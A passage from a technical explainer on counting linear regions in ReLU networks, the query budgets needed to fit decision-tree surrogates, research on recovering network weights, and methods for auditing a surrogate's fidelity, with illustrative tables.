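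In the table, the output is zero in two neighbouring intervals, although different neurons are on in each. An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on, so this network has five activation regions but only four linear regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in use. A small network in their paper has three to seven regions, depending on the definition.

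They also prove that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one region. A query budget based on the number of regions therefore usually has to rely on bounds.

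### The largest possible number

In a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and $d$ inputs, $N$ hyperplanes divide the space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i}$$

regions. Hyperplanes in general position, which random ones almost always are, reach this maximum. For $N = 100$ and $d = 10$, it is about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$.

Deeper networks can have many more. Serra and colleagues quote a formula that Montúfar and colleagues proved in 2014. For layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $d$, some choice of weights gives at least

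$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions. If the 100 neurons form five layers of 20, this is about $6.8 \times 10^{17}$. Serra and colleagues' own upper bound for the same layers is about $8.9 \times 10^{28}$, so the true maximum lies somewhere in that huge range.

For a network with a single input, the maximum number of linear regions is exactly the product of $n_l + 1$ over the layers, where $n_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. One layer of 100 neurons can divide the input into 101 intervals, while five layers of 20 can divide it into 4,084,101.

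Reaching such numbers takes very precise weights. One construction produces a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from $3n + 4$ neurons, so 64 neurons are enough for more than a million teeth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added a little random noise to the weights of such a network, and most of the teeth disappeared.

Training doesn't find weights like these easily either. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers to reproduce functions with a known number of linear pieces. For eight pieces, the smallest network that succeeded had 150 neurons, although the theoretical minimum is three. For 24 pieces, no network succeeded, even the largest, which had 192 neurons.

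### The number in random and trained networks

For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons $N$, regardless of the number of layers. They also counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image in networks that classify handwritten digits. The count was close to $N$ before training, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of $N$ throughout.

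A neuron cuts a line in many places only if its input crosses the switching point many times. This requires either an input that swings widely or a switching point in exactly the right place. Random weights rarely produce either, and gradient descent seems to have trouble learning either.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend the result to $d$ inputs. They count activation regions, of which there are always at least as many as linear regions and usually about the same number. For a cube above some minimum size, and a network with at least as many neurons as inputs,

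$$\frac{\text{average number of regions in the cube}}{\text{volume of the cube}} \;\le\; \frac{(TN)^d}{d!}.$$

If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound is $2^N$. The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are random with continuous distributions, and that no two connections share a weight, which rules out convolutional networks. It also assumes that the neurons' gradients are bounded on average and that the biases don't cluster too tightly around particular values. The constant $T$ depends on these last two conditions.

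The bound applies to the average over random networks, so an individual network can exceed it. Hanin and Rolnick also don't prove that training keeps the gradients and biases within fixed limits. Their evidence for trained networks is experimental. On two-dimensional slices through the space of digit images, the number of regions started near $N^2/2$ and changed little during training. Networks that had to memorise random labels ended up with somewhat more regions, unless the task was too hard for them to learn.

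### One query per region

The theorem doesn't give a value for $T$, but Hanin and Rolnick argue informally that a typical network has at most about $N^d/d!$ regions in the whole space, which corresponds to $T = 1$. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, this gives

$$\frac{100^{10}}{10!} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{13}.$$

At a million queries a second, querying each region once would take about 320 days. The table shows how quickly this time grows with the number of inputs.

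| Inputs | Bound for 100 neurons, $T = 1$ | Time at a million queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.005 seconds |
| 5 | 83 million | 83 seconds |
| 10 | $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 320 days |
| 20 | $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 130 million years |

These are upper bounds, and the real number of regions may be far smaller. They are also very sensitive to $T$, which the formula raises to the power $d$. With ten inputs, doubling $T$ turns 320 days into about 900 years.

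Exact counts give some idea of how many linear regions a network has in practice. Qi and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on randomly placed points with random labels, and counted all its regions in the square [−1, 1]².

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
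| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The square has an area of 4, so 1,151 regions correspond to $T \approx 0.25$, and 4,229 correspond to $T \approx 0.48$. If these values also held for ten inputs, the 320 days would shrink to 26 seconds at $T \approx 0.25$ and five hours at $T \approx 0.48$. The 320-day estimate could therefore be too high by a factor of a million, although measurements with two inputs can't establish $T$ for ten.

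With three inputs, the same architecture had about 12,657 regions in the cube from −1 to 1 before training, or $T \approx 0.22$. After 100 passes, it had 12,209 regions when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000.

The fall to 41 regions is much larger than the changes Hanin and Rolnick describe as typical. The network with 41 regions also failed to form a useful boundary between the classes, so its low count reflects a failure to learn. Fitting random labels is an artificial task, and networks that learn a regular pattern may behave differently.

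Counting linear regions is slow even for tiny networks. Serra and colleagues counted the regions of digit classifiers with 22 hidden neurons, which can have at most $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, activation regions. The slowest configuration had a median runtime of 240,000, presumably in seconds, or nearly three days. Serra and Ramalingam estimate the number of regions for the same networks much faster in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018). They also use the trained weights to tighten the upper bound. This removed most of the gap between the bound and the true count when the second layer had a single neuron, but less than 4% of it when both layers had at least four.

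### Regions near the data

The regions that matter for a surrogate are those that contain inputs from the target distribution. If a network had unusually many regions near real data, an average over the whole cube would be misleading.

Hanin and Rolnick measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest region boundary in digit classifiers. Throughout training, the average was between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$. Training and test images gave similar results, so the regions don't seem to be much smaller around real data.

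Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, trained small networks to distinguish zeros from fours in images of 6 by 6 pixels, and estimated how many regions a small sphere around a point could contain. The estimates were higher around training images than around arbitrary points, even though the boundaries tended to move away from the training images during training. But these estimates are upper bounds. The method counts the $C$ neurons that might switch somewhere in the sphere and allows for $2^C$ regions, most of which may not exist, so Hanin and Rolnick's distances are more direct evidence.

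Real data also tend to have fewer directions of variation than the network has inputs. Photographs of one object from every angle have thousands of pixels but only two or three directions of variation. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem for lines also covers any fixed curve through the input space, so the average number of regions along the curve grows only in proportion to $N$. By analogy, a surface with $k$ directions of variation would cross something like $N^k/k!$ regions, however many inputs the network has. For $N = 100$ and $k = 3$, that is about 167,000.

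Their counts on flat slices through digit images fit this pattern for $k = 2$, but real images lie on curved surfaces. Qi and colleagues mention recent work that measures the density of regions over the input distribution, which is closer to what a fitter needs. A low count on those curved surfaces is also of limited use to someone who wants agreement beyond the training data, because many of the inputs they care about lie elsewhere.

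### Many regions, few queries

A network can have trillions of regions and still be easy to imitate, because most of the regions may make no difference to its answers. Suppose the three-neuron network approves an input when its output exceeds 1. It then approves every input below −1 or above 1, so a tree with two cuts matches it exactly, even though the network has five activation regions.

The difference can be much greater with more inputs. Take a network with ten inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

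$$x_1 - 0.5 + 0.0001\,(\pm h_1 \pm h_2 \pm \dots \pm h_{100}),$$

where $h_1, \dots, h_{100}$ are neurons with random boundaries and outputs between 0 and 1. The neurons can divide the space into a vast number of regions, and the factor of 0.0001 doesn't move their boundaries. But together they change the score by at most 0.01. The network's answer therefore depends only on whether $x_1$ exceeds 0.5, except when $x_1$ is within 0.01 of that value. A tree with a single cut at 0.5 agrees with the network on at least 98% of uniform inputs, and about 100 random queries would typically place the cut to within 0.01 or so.

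This network is artificial, but trained networks may be somewhat similar. Neighbouring regions differ in whether a single neuron is active, and if that neuron has little influence on the output, the two linear functions are nearly the same. The worst-case rates for active sampling have a similar limitation because they are based on the most irregular boundary possible.

### Few regions, many queries

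One query per region can also be far too few. The loan network has only two regions in the unit square, one on each side of the diagonal. Suppose the fitter queries one applicant in each, the first with an income of 0.2 and savings of 0.7, and the second with an income of 0.7 and savings of 0.2. The network refuses both. A surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with the network on both applicants but is wrong on a quarter of the square, because the boundary between approval and refusal runs through the interior of both regions.

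A linear function of $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ coefficients, so determining it takes at least $d + 1$ scores from the same region. With ten inputs, each region needs at least 11 scores, which extends the 320 days to nearly ten years. If the network returns only labels, a region that contains both classes needs even more queries.

The fitter also has to find an input in each region, and without access to the weights it has to guess. Even if all $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ regions were equally large, reaching every one with random queries would take, on average, about 31 times as many queries as there are regions, or some 27 years, because many queries would land in regions already found. Real regions vary in size, which makes this worse. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Balestriero and LeCun that uniform sampling becomes exponentially inefficient at finding small regions as the number of input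 variables grows.

The number of queries can exceed the number of regions even if the network is tiny. In Jagielski and colleagues' worst case, finding one small region of a two-layer network 12 units wide can take about 4.3 billion queries, although the network has at most 24 units and therefore at most 17 million activation regions.

### Recovering a network exactly

Methods that reconstruct a network's weights give the clearest evidence that the number of queries can be smaller than the number of linear regions. Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), prove that the arrangement of linear regions determines the architecture, weights and biases of a deep ReLU network, up to changes that don't affect what the network computes, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. They also give an algorithm that recovers networks from their outputs alone, and demonstrate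 it on trained and untrained networks.

Carlini and colleagues published another method in 2020. According to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), their method assumes that the architecture is known, and Rolnick and Kording's takes less computing time but many more queries. Both methods use numerical outputs, not class labels. Their success on some networks doesn't contradict the worst case above, because no method can reconstruct a region that no query reaches.

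Far fewer queries than regions can be enough because the regions are not independent. A network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 1,201 parameters (1,000 weights and 100 biases in the hidden layer, and 100 weights and one bias in the output layer), and these determine the linear functions in all $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ regions. Crossing a neuron's boundary in a given direction changes the slope of the output by the same amount everywhere along that boundary, whichever other neurons are on. Information about a neuron from a query in one region therefore also applies in billions of others.

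Each score gives one equation, so determining the parameters takes at least about 1,201 scores in principle. Practical methods need more, but they don't have to visit every region. Learned copies benefit from the same shared structure, which helps explain why Tramèr and colleagues could make a nearly exact copy with five queries per parameter.

### Why a small tree can't do the same

A decision tree has no parameters that apply across the whole input space in this way. Each leaf has its own class, and learning one leaf's class gives no information about another's. If the fitter reconstructs the network's weights, the result is another network that is just as hard to read as the first.

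The shape of a tree's cuts is also an obstacle, because each cut tests only one feature. Suppose a network approves an input when the sum of its ten features, each between 0 and 1, exceeds 5. Its score is a single linear function, so it has one linear region, and its scores on 11 well-chosen inputs determine it exactly. But a tree that cuts three of the features at 0.5 has eight leaves and agrees with the network on only about 67% of uniformly drawn inputs. Cutting all ten features takes 1,024 leaves and raises agreement to about 82%. The remaining disagreement is approximation error, which knowing the network's formula does not reduce.

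Other kinds of surrogate can share more structure. One of TREPAN's m-of-n tests, which checks whether at least six of the ten features exceed 0.5, reaches the same 82% with a single node. A short program can add up the features, compare the total with 5, and match the network perfectly, because the network's rule is itself short. A program that reproduced 100 interacting neurons would need as many numbers as the network and would be no easier to understand.

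### A budget based on the surrogate's size

The limited size of a readable surrogate does have one advantage, which is that fitting it takes relatively few queries. Suppose the tree must have ten leaves, and each of its nine cuts compares one of ten features with one of 100 possible thresholds. There are then about $5 \times 10^{33}$ possible trees. Call this number $M$, and suppose the fitter draws $n$ random queries from the target distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true average, the measured disagreement of every one of these trees is within $\varepsilon$ of its true disagreement with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that

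$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this gives about 406,000 queries, which take less than half a second at the rate assumed above. The ten-leaf tree that agrees most often with the network on these queries has a true disagreement rate at most two percentage points above that of the best possible ten-leaf tree. A greedy learner may not find that tree, no matter how many queries it uses.

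The formula depends on the number of possible trees, not on the network, so the budget is the same whether the network has two linear regions or $10^{13}$. The number of features also matters much less than it does for covering regions. With 1,000 features instead of ten, the budget rises only to about 614,000 queries.

The guarantee covers only average agreement, so a tree can meet it and still disagree with the network throughout a linear region that contains one input in a million.

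## Measuring how far agreement extends

A surrogate that agrees with a network on 99% of inputs may have errors scattered everywhere, or it may be wrong throughout one region. To tell which, whoever checks the surrogate has to measure fidelity separately in different parts of the input space. Such an audit can go in this order:

1. Set aside audit queries before fitting, and never fit the surrogate to them. If an audit leads to a repair, draw new queries for the next audit.
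2. Measure fidelity on held-out rows of the original data.
3. Measure it on generated inputs, and describe the generator.
4. Measure it under each shift that people expect, by name.
5. Measure it on inputs that the network gets wrong.
6. Find the subgroup with the lowest fidelity and report that figure next to the average.
7. State how many queries the fitting and the audit used, and which distribution each set came from.

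Evaluations need to report fidelity separately for held-out rows and generated inputs, because the model-extraction experiments showed that either figure can be higher. Developers can also build a network that behaves differently on synthetic inputs, so an audit needs to include realistic inputs too.

It helps to test a shift at several strengths. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, for example, rotated and rescaled the inputs' covariance by an amount from 0 to 1. Plotting fidelity against that amount shows how large a shift the surrogate can take before its fidelity becomes unacceptable.

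### What a sample without disagreements proves

Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of some distribution. The probability that $n$ independent draws from it all agree is $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest disagreement that such a sample leaves plausible:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the surrogate and the network agree on all of 3,000 draws, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.1% of the distribution. One disagreement in the sample raises the bound to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

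The calculation is valid only if the surrogate was final before the auditor drew the inputs, and it applies only to the distribution they came from. For any other distribution, the auditor has to rely on the density-ratio bound, which is often too weak to help.

A subgroup that makes up one in 10,000 inputs has a 74% chance of being absent from the 3,000 draws. The surrogate could disagree with the network on every member of that subgroup, and this would be only 0.01% of the distribution, well within the bound. An auditor needs about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one member.

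If a subgroup makes up about one in 10,000 inputs, showing that disagreement within it is below 1% takes about 300 members, and finding that many takes about three million draws from the whole distribution. Sampling directly from the subgroup takes only 300 queries, but only works if someone knows which subgroup to check and can generate realistic members of it. Where a solver can prove a leaf correct, the proof also covers rare subgroups.

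Selecting the subgroup with the lowest measured fidelity biases that measurement downward. Suppose true fidelity is 95% in each of 20 subgroups and the auditor tests 50 inputs from each. By chance alone, the worst subgroup will typically have a measured fidelity of 88% or 90%. The auditor can correct for this by drawing a fresh sample from that subgroup and reporting the new figure. If all 20 upper bounds on the disagreement rate have to hold at once with 95% confidence, each subgroup needs about twice as many draws.

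### A guarantee for trees extracted from language models

TREPAC, the tree-extraction algorithm in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, gets its guarantee from the same queries it uses for fitting. Because it chooses the tree after seeing the answers, the guarantee has to cover every tree it might have chosen. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of permitted trees, $m$ the number of queries and $k$ the number of disagreements allowed among them. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every permitted tree with at most $k$ disagreements has a true disagreement of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that $m \ge k/\varepsilon$ and

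$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k.$$

The researchers applied this to four language models based on BERT, an early transformer. Each model filled in the missing first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the tree had to predict whether the model gave a higher probability to "she" or "he". Five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations give 360 possible sentences.

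They set $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. For trees with three internal nodes, they took $|\mathcal{H}|$ to be $3^{22}$, or about 31 billion, because the sentences have 22 yes-or-no features. With these values, allowing up to ten disagreements requires 277 queries. If the tree stays within that limit, its fidelity is at least 80%, with 90% confidence, on sentences drawn from this template. The guarantee doesn't extend to other occupations, or even to the same facts in different words.

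The guarantee is also loose for a study of occupational bias. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5%, so if all sentences are equally likely, a tree could disagree with the network on every sentence about a nurse and still meet the guarantee. A tree with at most ten disagreements in 277 queries probably does much better than the guarantee requires. But 277 sentences drawn with repetition include only about 193 different ones. Querying all 360 would give the tree's exact fidelity, and it would have been practical, since generating the training sets took between 85 and 510 seconds.

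Far fewer queries can also establish the same figure if they are held out. For one finished tree, 11 fresh queries without a disagreement are enough, because $0.8^{11}$ is about 0.086. Of the 277 queries, about 121 are needed because the tree can be chosen from 31 billion, and nearly all the rest are needed because ten disagreements are allowed.

The theorem assumes that some permitted tree matches the network exactly, but a readable surrogate rarely does. This matters less than it might seem, because the proof adds up the chances of being misled by each bad tree, and that sum doesn't depend on whether a perfect tree exists.

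### Linear surrogates on the poorest homes

For numerical outputs, Eshbaugh measures fidelity with a linearity score. If $f$ is the network and $g$ a linear surrogate fitted to its outputs, the score is

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

Agreement here is the R² of the surrogate against the network, which is negative when the surrogate predicts the network's outputs worse than a constant would. The table gives the full results of the California house-price test from Eshbaugh's poster, in which the training data came only from the middle 80% of incomes. The errors are root-mean-square errors against the actual prices.

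| Homes, by income | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Only a direct comparison of the two models' outputs revealed that the surrogate's fidelity to the network dropped for the lowest-income homes. Measured against prices, the surrogate's error was smaller for these homes than in the training range, and it exceeded the network's error by less.

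Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour on these homes, but the narrower spread of outputs suggested earlier could explain much of it. The average squared gap between the models is 35% of the variance of the network's outputs in the middle range and 71% in the lowest tenth. If the variance in the lowest tenth were about half that in the middle range, the gap would be about the same in both. An audit of numerical outputs should therefore report the typical gap in the output's units, such as dollars, as well as the score.

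### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

A common way to study a network is to compress its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, into fewer dimensions. This assumes that the simplified version still behaves like the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* shows that this assumption can fail under distribution shift, since simplified transformers matched the originals less well on tests of systematic generalisation than on familiar kinds of input. A tree could well depart further from the network on unfamiliar inputs, because it keeps none of the network's structure, while these simplified versions keep much of it.

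### Agreement on the network's own mistakes

Developers often read a surrogate to find out why a network goes wrong, so the surrogate has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *NN2Rules* measures agreement on each separately, using four two-class data sets. The table compares a tree, fitted to the network's labels on the training rows without generated inputs, with a shortened list of rules taken from the network's weights.

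| Data set | Tree, all test inputs | Tree, network's mistakes | Shortened rules, all test inputs | Shortened rules, network's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.9% | 85.5% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 93.6% | 90.4% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 98.4% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car ratings | 95.1% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The tree's fidelity was always lower on examples the network misclassified. With two classes, a tree that disagrees with the network on one of these examples must be right. The tree for car ratings was therefore almost as accurate as the network (96.0% against 96.2%), but it classified most of these examples correctly, so it couldn't explain the network's mistakes. A tree trained on the true labels, without the network, reproduced slightly more of the mistakes (46.2%).

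The car figures are based on very few cases. The percentages imply that the network made about 13 mistakes on the test set and that the tree reproduced five of them. A 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 14% to 68%.

The full rule lists agree with the network on every possible input, once numerical features have been divided into bins. For nursery admissions, the full list has 280 rules, and the researchers dropped the 38 that no training row satisfied. Fidelity fell by only 1.5 points on the whole test set, but by 47 points on the inputs the network misclassified. Nearly half of those inputs evidently matched rules for combinations of feature values that never occurred in training.

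Fidelity on the network's mistakes is partly a test of agreement beyond the training data. Generated inputs might improve this fidelity, but the researchers didn't test whether they do. An audit can measure it only on inputs with known true labels, which generated inputs usually lack.

### Averages over different groups

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models with public weights can stand in for models available only through a paid service. These surrogates aren't interpretable, but the results show how an overall score can mislead. The study compared how strongly Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o favoured "yes" on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The squared correlation was 0.66 across all the questions, but only 0.42 among those whose correct answer was "yes" and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was "no". Much of the overall agreement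 came from both models telling the two groups apart.

A similar problem affects trees when one class is much more common. If a network refuses 95% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 95%, but it disagrees with the network about every approval. An audit should therefore report fidelity for each class the network assigns. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. For a tree, the obvious regions are its leaves, since each leaf is a separate rule that a reader might rely on.

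Chlenski and colleagues also removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and compared the effects on each model's answer. Across all pairs of the 11 models they tested, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. Models that gave the same answers often depended on different sentences.

For a tree, the equivalent test uses pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. The auditor finds pairs that the network puts in different classes and counts how often the tree does too. Most small differences in the input alter neither model's prediction, so counting every pair would make agreement look high even if the tree missed most of the cases where the network's prediction changes.

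### Telling approximation error from sampling error

When an audit finds low fidelity, the fitter needs to know whether to run more queries or allow a larger surrogate. Two curves help to separate the causes:

1. Keep the surrogate's size fixed and increase the number of queries, measuring fidelity on fresh inputs each time. If fidelity rises, sampling error was part of the problem.
2. When that curve flattens, keep the larger set of queries and increase the surrogate's size. If fidelity rises now, the smaller surrogate had approximation error.

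The order matters because a larger surrogate may have no use for its extra size until the right queries are available. For the loan network from the beginning, fidelity over the whole square was:

| Cuts allowed | 60 applicants only | 30 queries in the empty corner added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 75% |
| Two | 75% | 99.5% |

Allowing a second cut before adding queries brings no improvement, because one cut already separates the 60 applicants perfectly. After the queries are added, the second cut removes nearly all the disagreement.

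The first curve can also be flat because the added queries come from the wrong region, as they would here if the fitter only added more real applicants. So before attributing the flatness to the surrogate's size, the fitter should draw some of the additional queries from the region where the audit found disagreement.

Eshbaugh's synthetic test is a clear case of approximation error. The network learned the curve $x \sin x$ between −4 and 4 with an R² of 0.98, but the linear surrogate scored −0.01. The curve is symmetric about zero, so the best straight line is flat, and more queries would not change that.

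The TREPAC experiments illustrate the second curve. As the trees grew from 3 to 18 internal nodes, they disagreed with the language models on fewer training sentences, and at 18 nodes they matched the models' choices on all of them. The two RoBERTa models, which had trained on more text than the BERT models, were harder to match with small trees. A larger tree can also do better on the training sentences by memorising answers, so an audit should draw the same curve on fresh queries.

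If neither curve moves, the learning algorithm may be the reason. A greedy algorithm can miss a small tree that matches the network, as it did when the network approved applicants with exactly one of two features above 0.5. An exact solver, or a few different starting cuts, would test this.

Choosing the best of many surrogate sizes on one sample makes that sample part of the fitting. The fitter should compute the curves on a separate validation sample and save the audit queries for testing the final surrogate.

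### An illustrative audit

Suppose a bank fits a ten-leaf tree to a network that approves or refuses loans. It uses 40,000 queries to fit the tree, half of them real applicants and half inputs with each feature drawn independently, and another 8,600 to audit it. The figures below are illustrative. The last column gives an upper limit on disagreement between the tree and the network, at 95% confidence for each row separately.

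| Audit inputs | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity | Upper limit on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out applicants | 3,000 | 120 | 96.0% | 4.6% |
| Held-out applicants whom the network refuses | 450 | 75 | 83.3% | 19.8% |
| Held-out applicants whom the network gets wrong | 300 | 51 | 83.0% | 21.0% |
| Generated inputs, features drawn independently | 3,000 | 330 | 89.0% | 12.0% |
| Applicants with incomes reduced by 20% | 1,000 | 70 | 93.0% | 8.5% |
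| Worst of 20 subgroups (under 25, no credit history), fresh sample | 300 | 60 | 80.0% | 24.2% |
| Leaf that refuses applicants with a recent default, fresh sample | 300 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% |
| Pairs in which 10% more income changes the network's decision | 60 | 36 | 40.0% | 70.7% |

Raising the incomes of 1,000 held-out applicants changed the network's decision for 60 of them. These cases are the pairs in the last row.

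The bank can rely on the leaf for recent defaults, at least for applicants like those in the sample. It shouldn't use the tree to tell a refused applicant whether a higher income would help, because the tree's decision changed in only 24 of the 60 cases where the network's did.

The bank draws the two curves on a validation sample of applicants under 25 with no credit history. Fidelity stays at about 80% when the bank adds 40,000 queries, many of them from this subgroup, but rises to 91% when it allows the tree 14 leaves instead of ten. The low figure was therefore mostly approximation error, and the bank has to decide whether the improvement justifies giving people four more leaves to read. If it adopts the larger tree, it needs fresh audit queries, because it made the change in response to the old ones.
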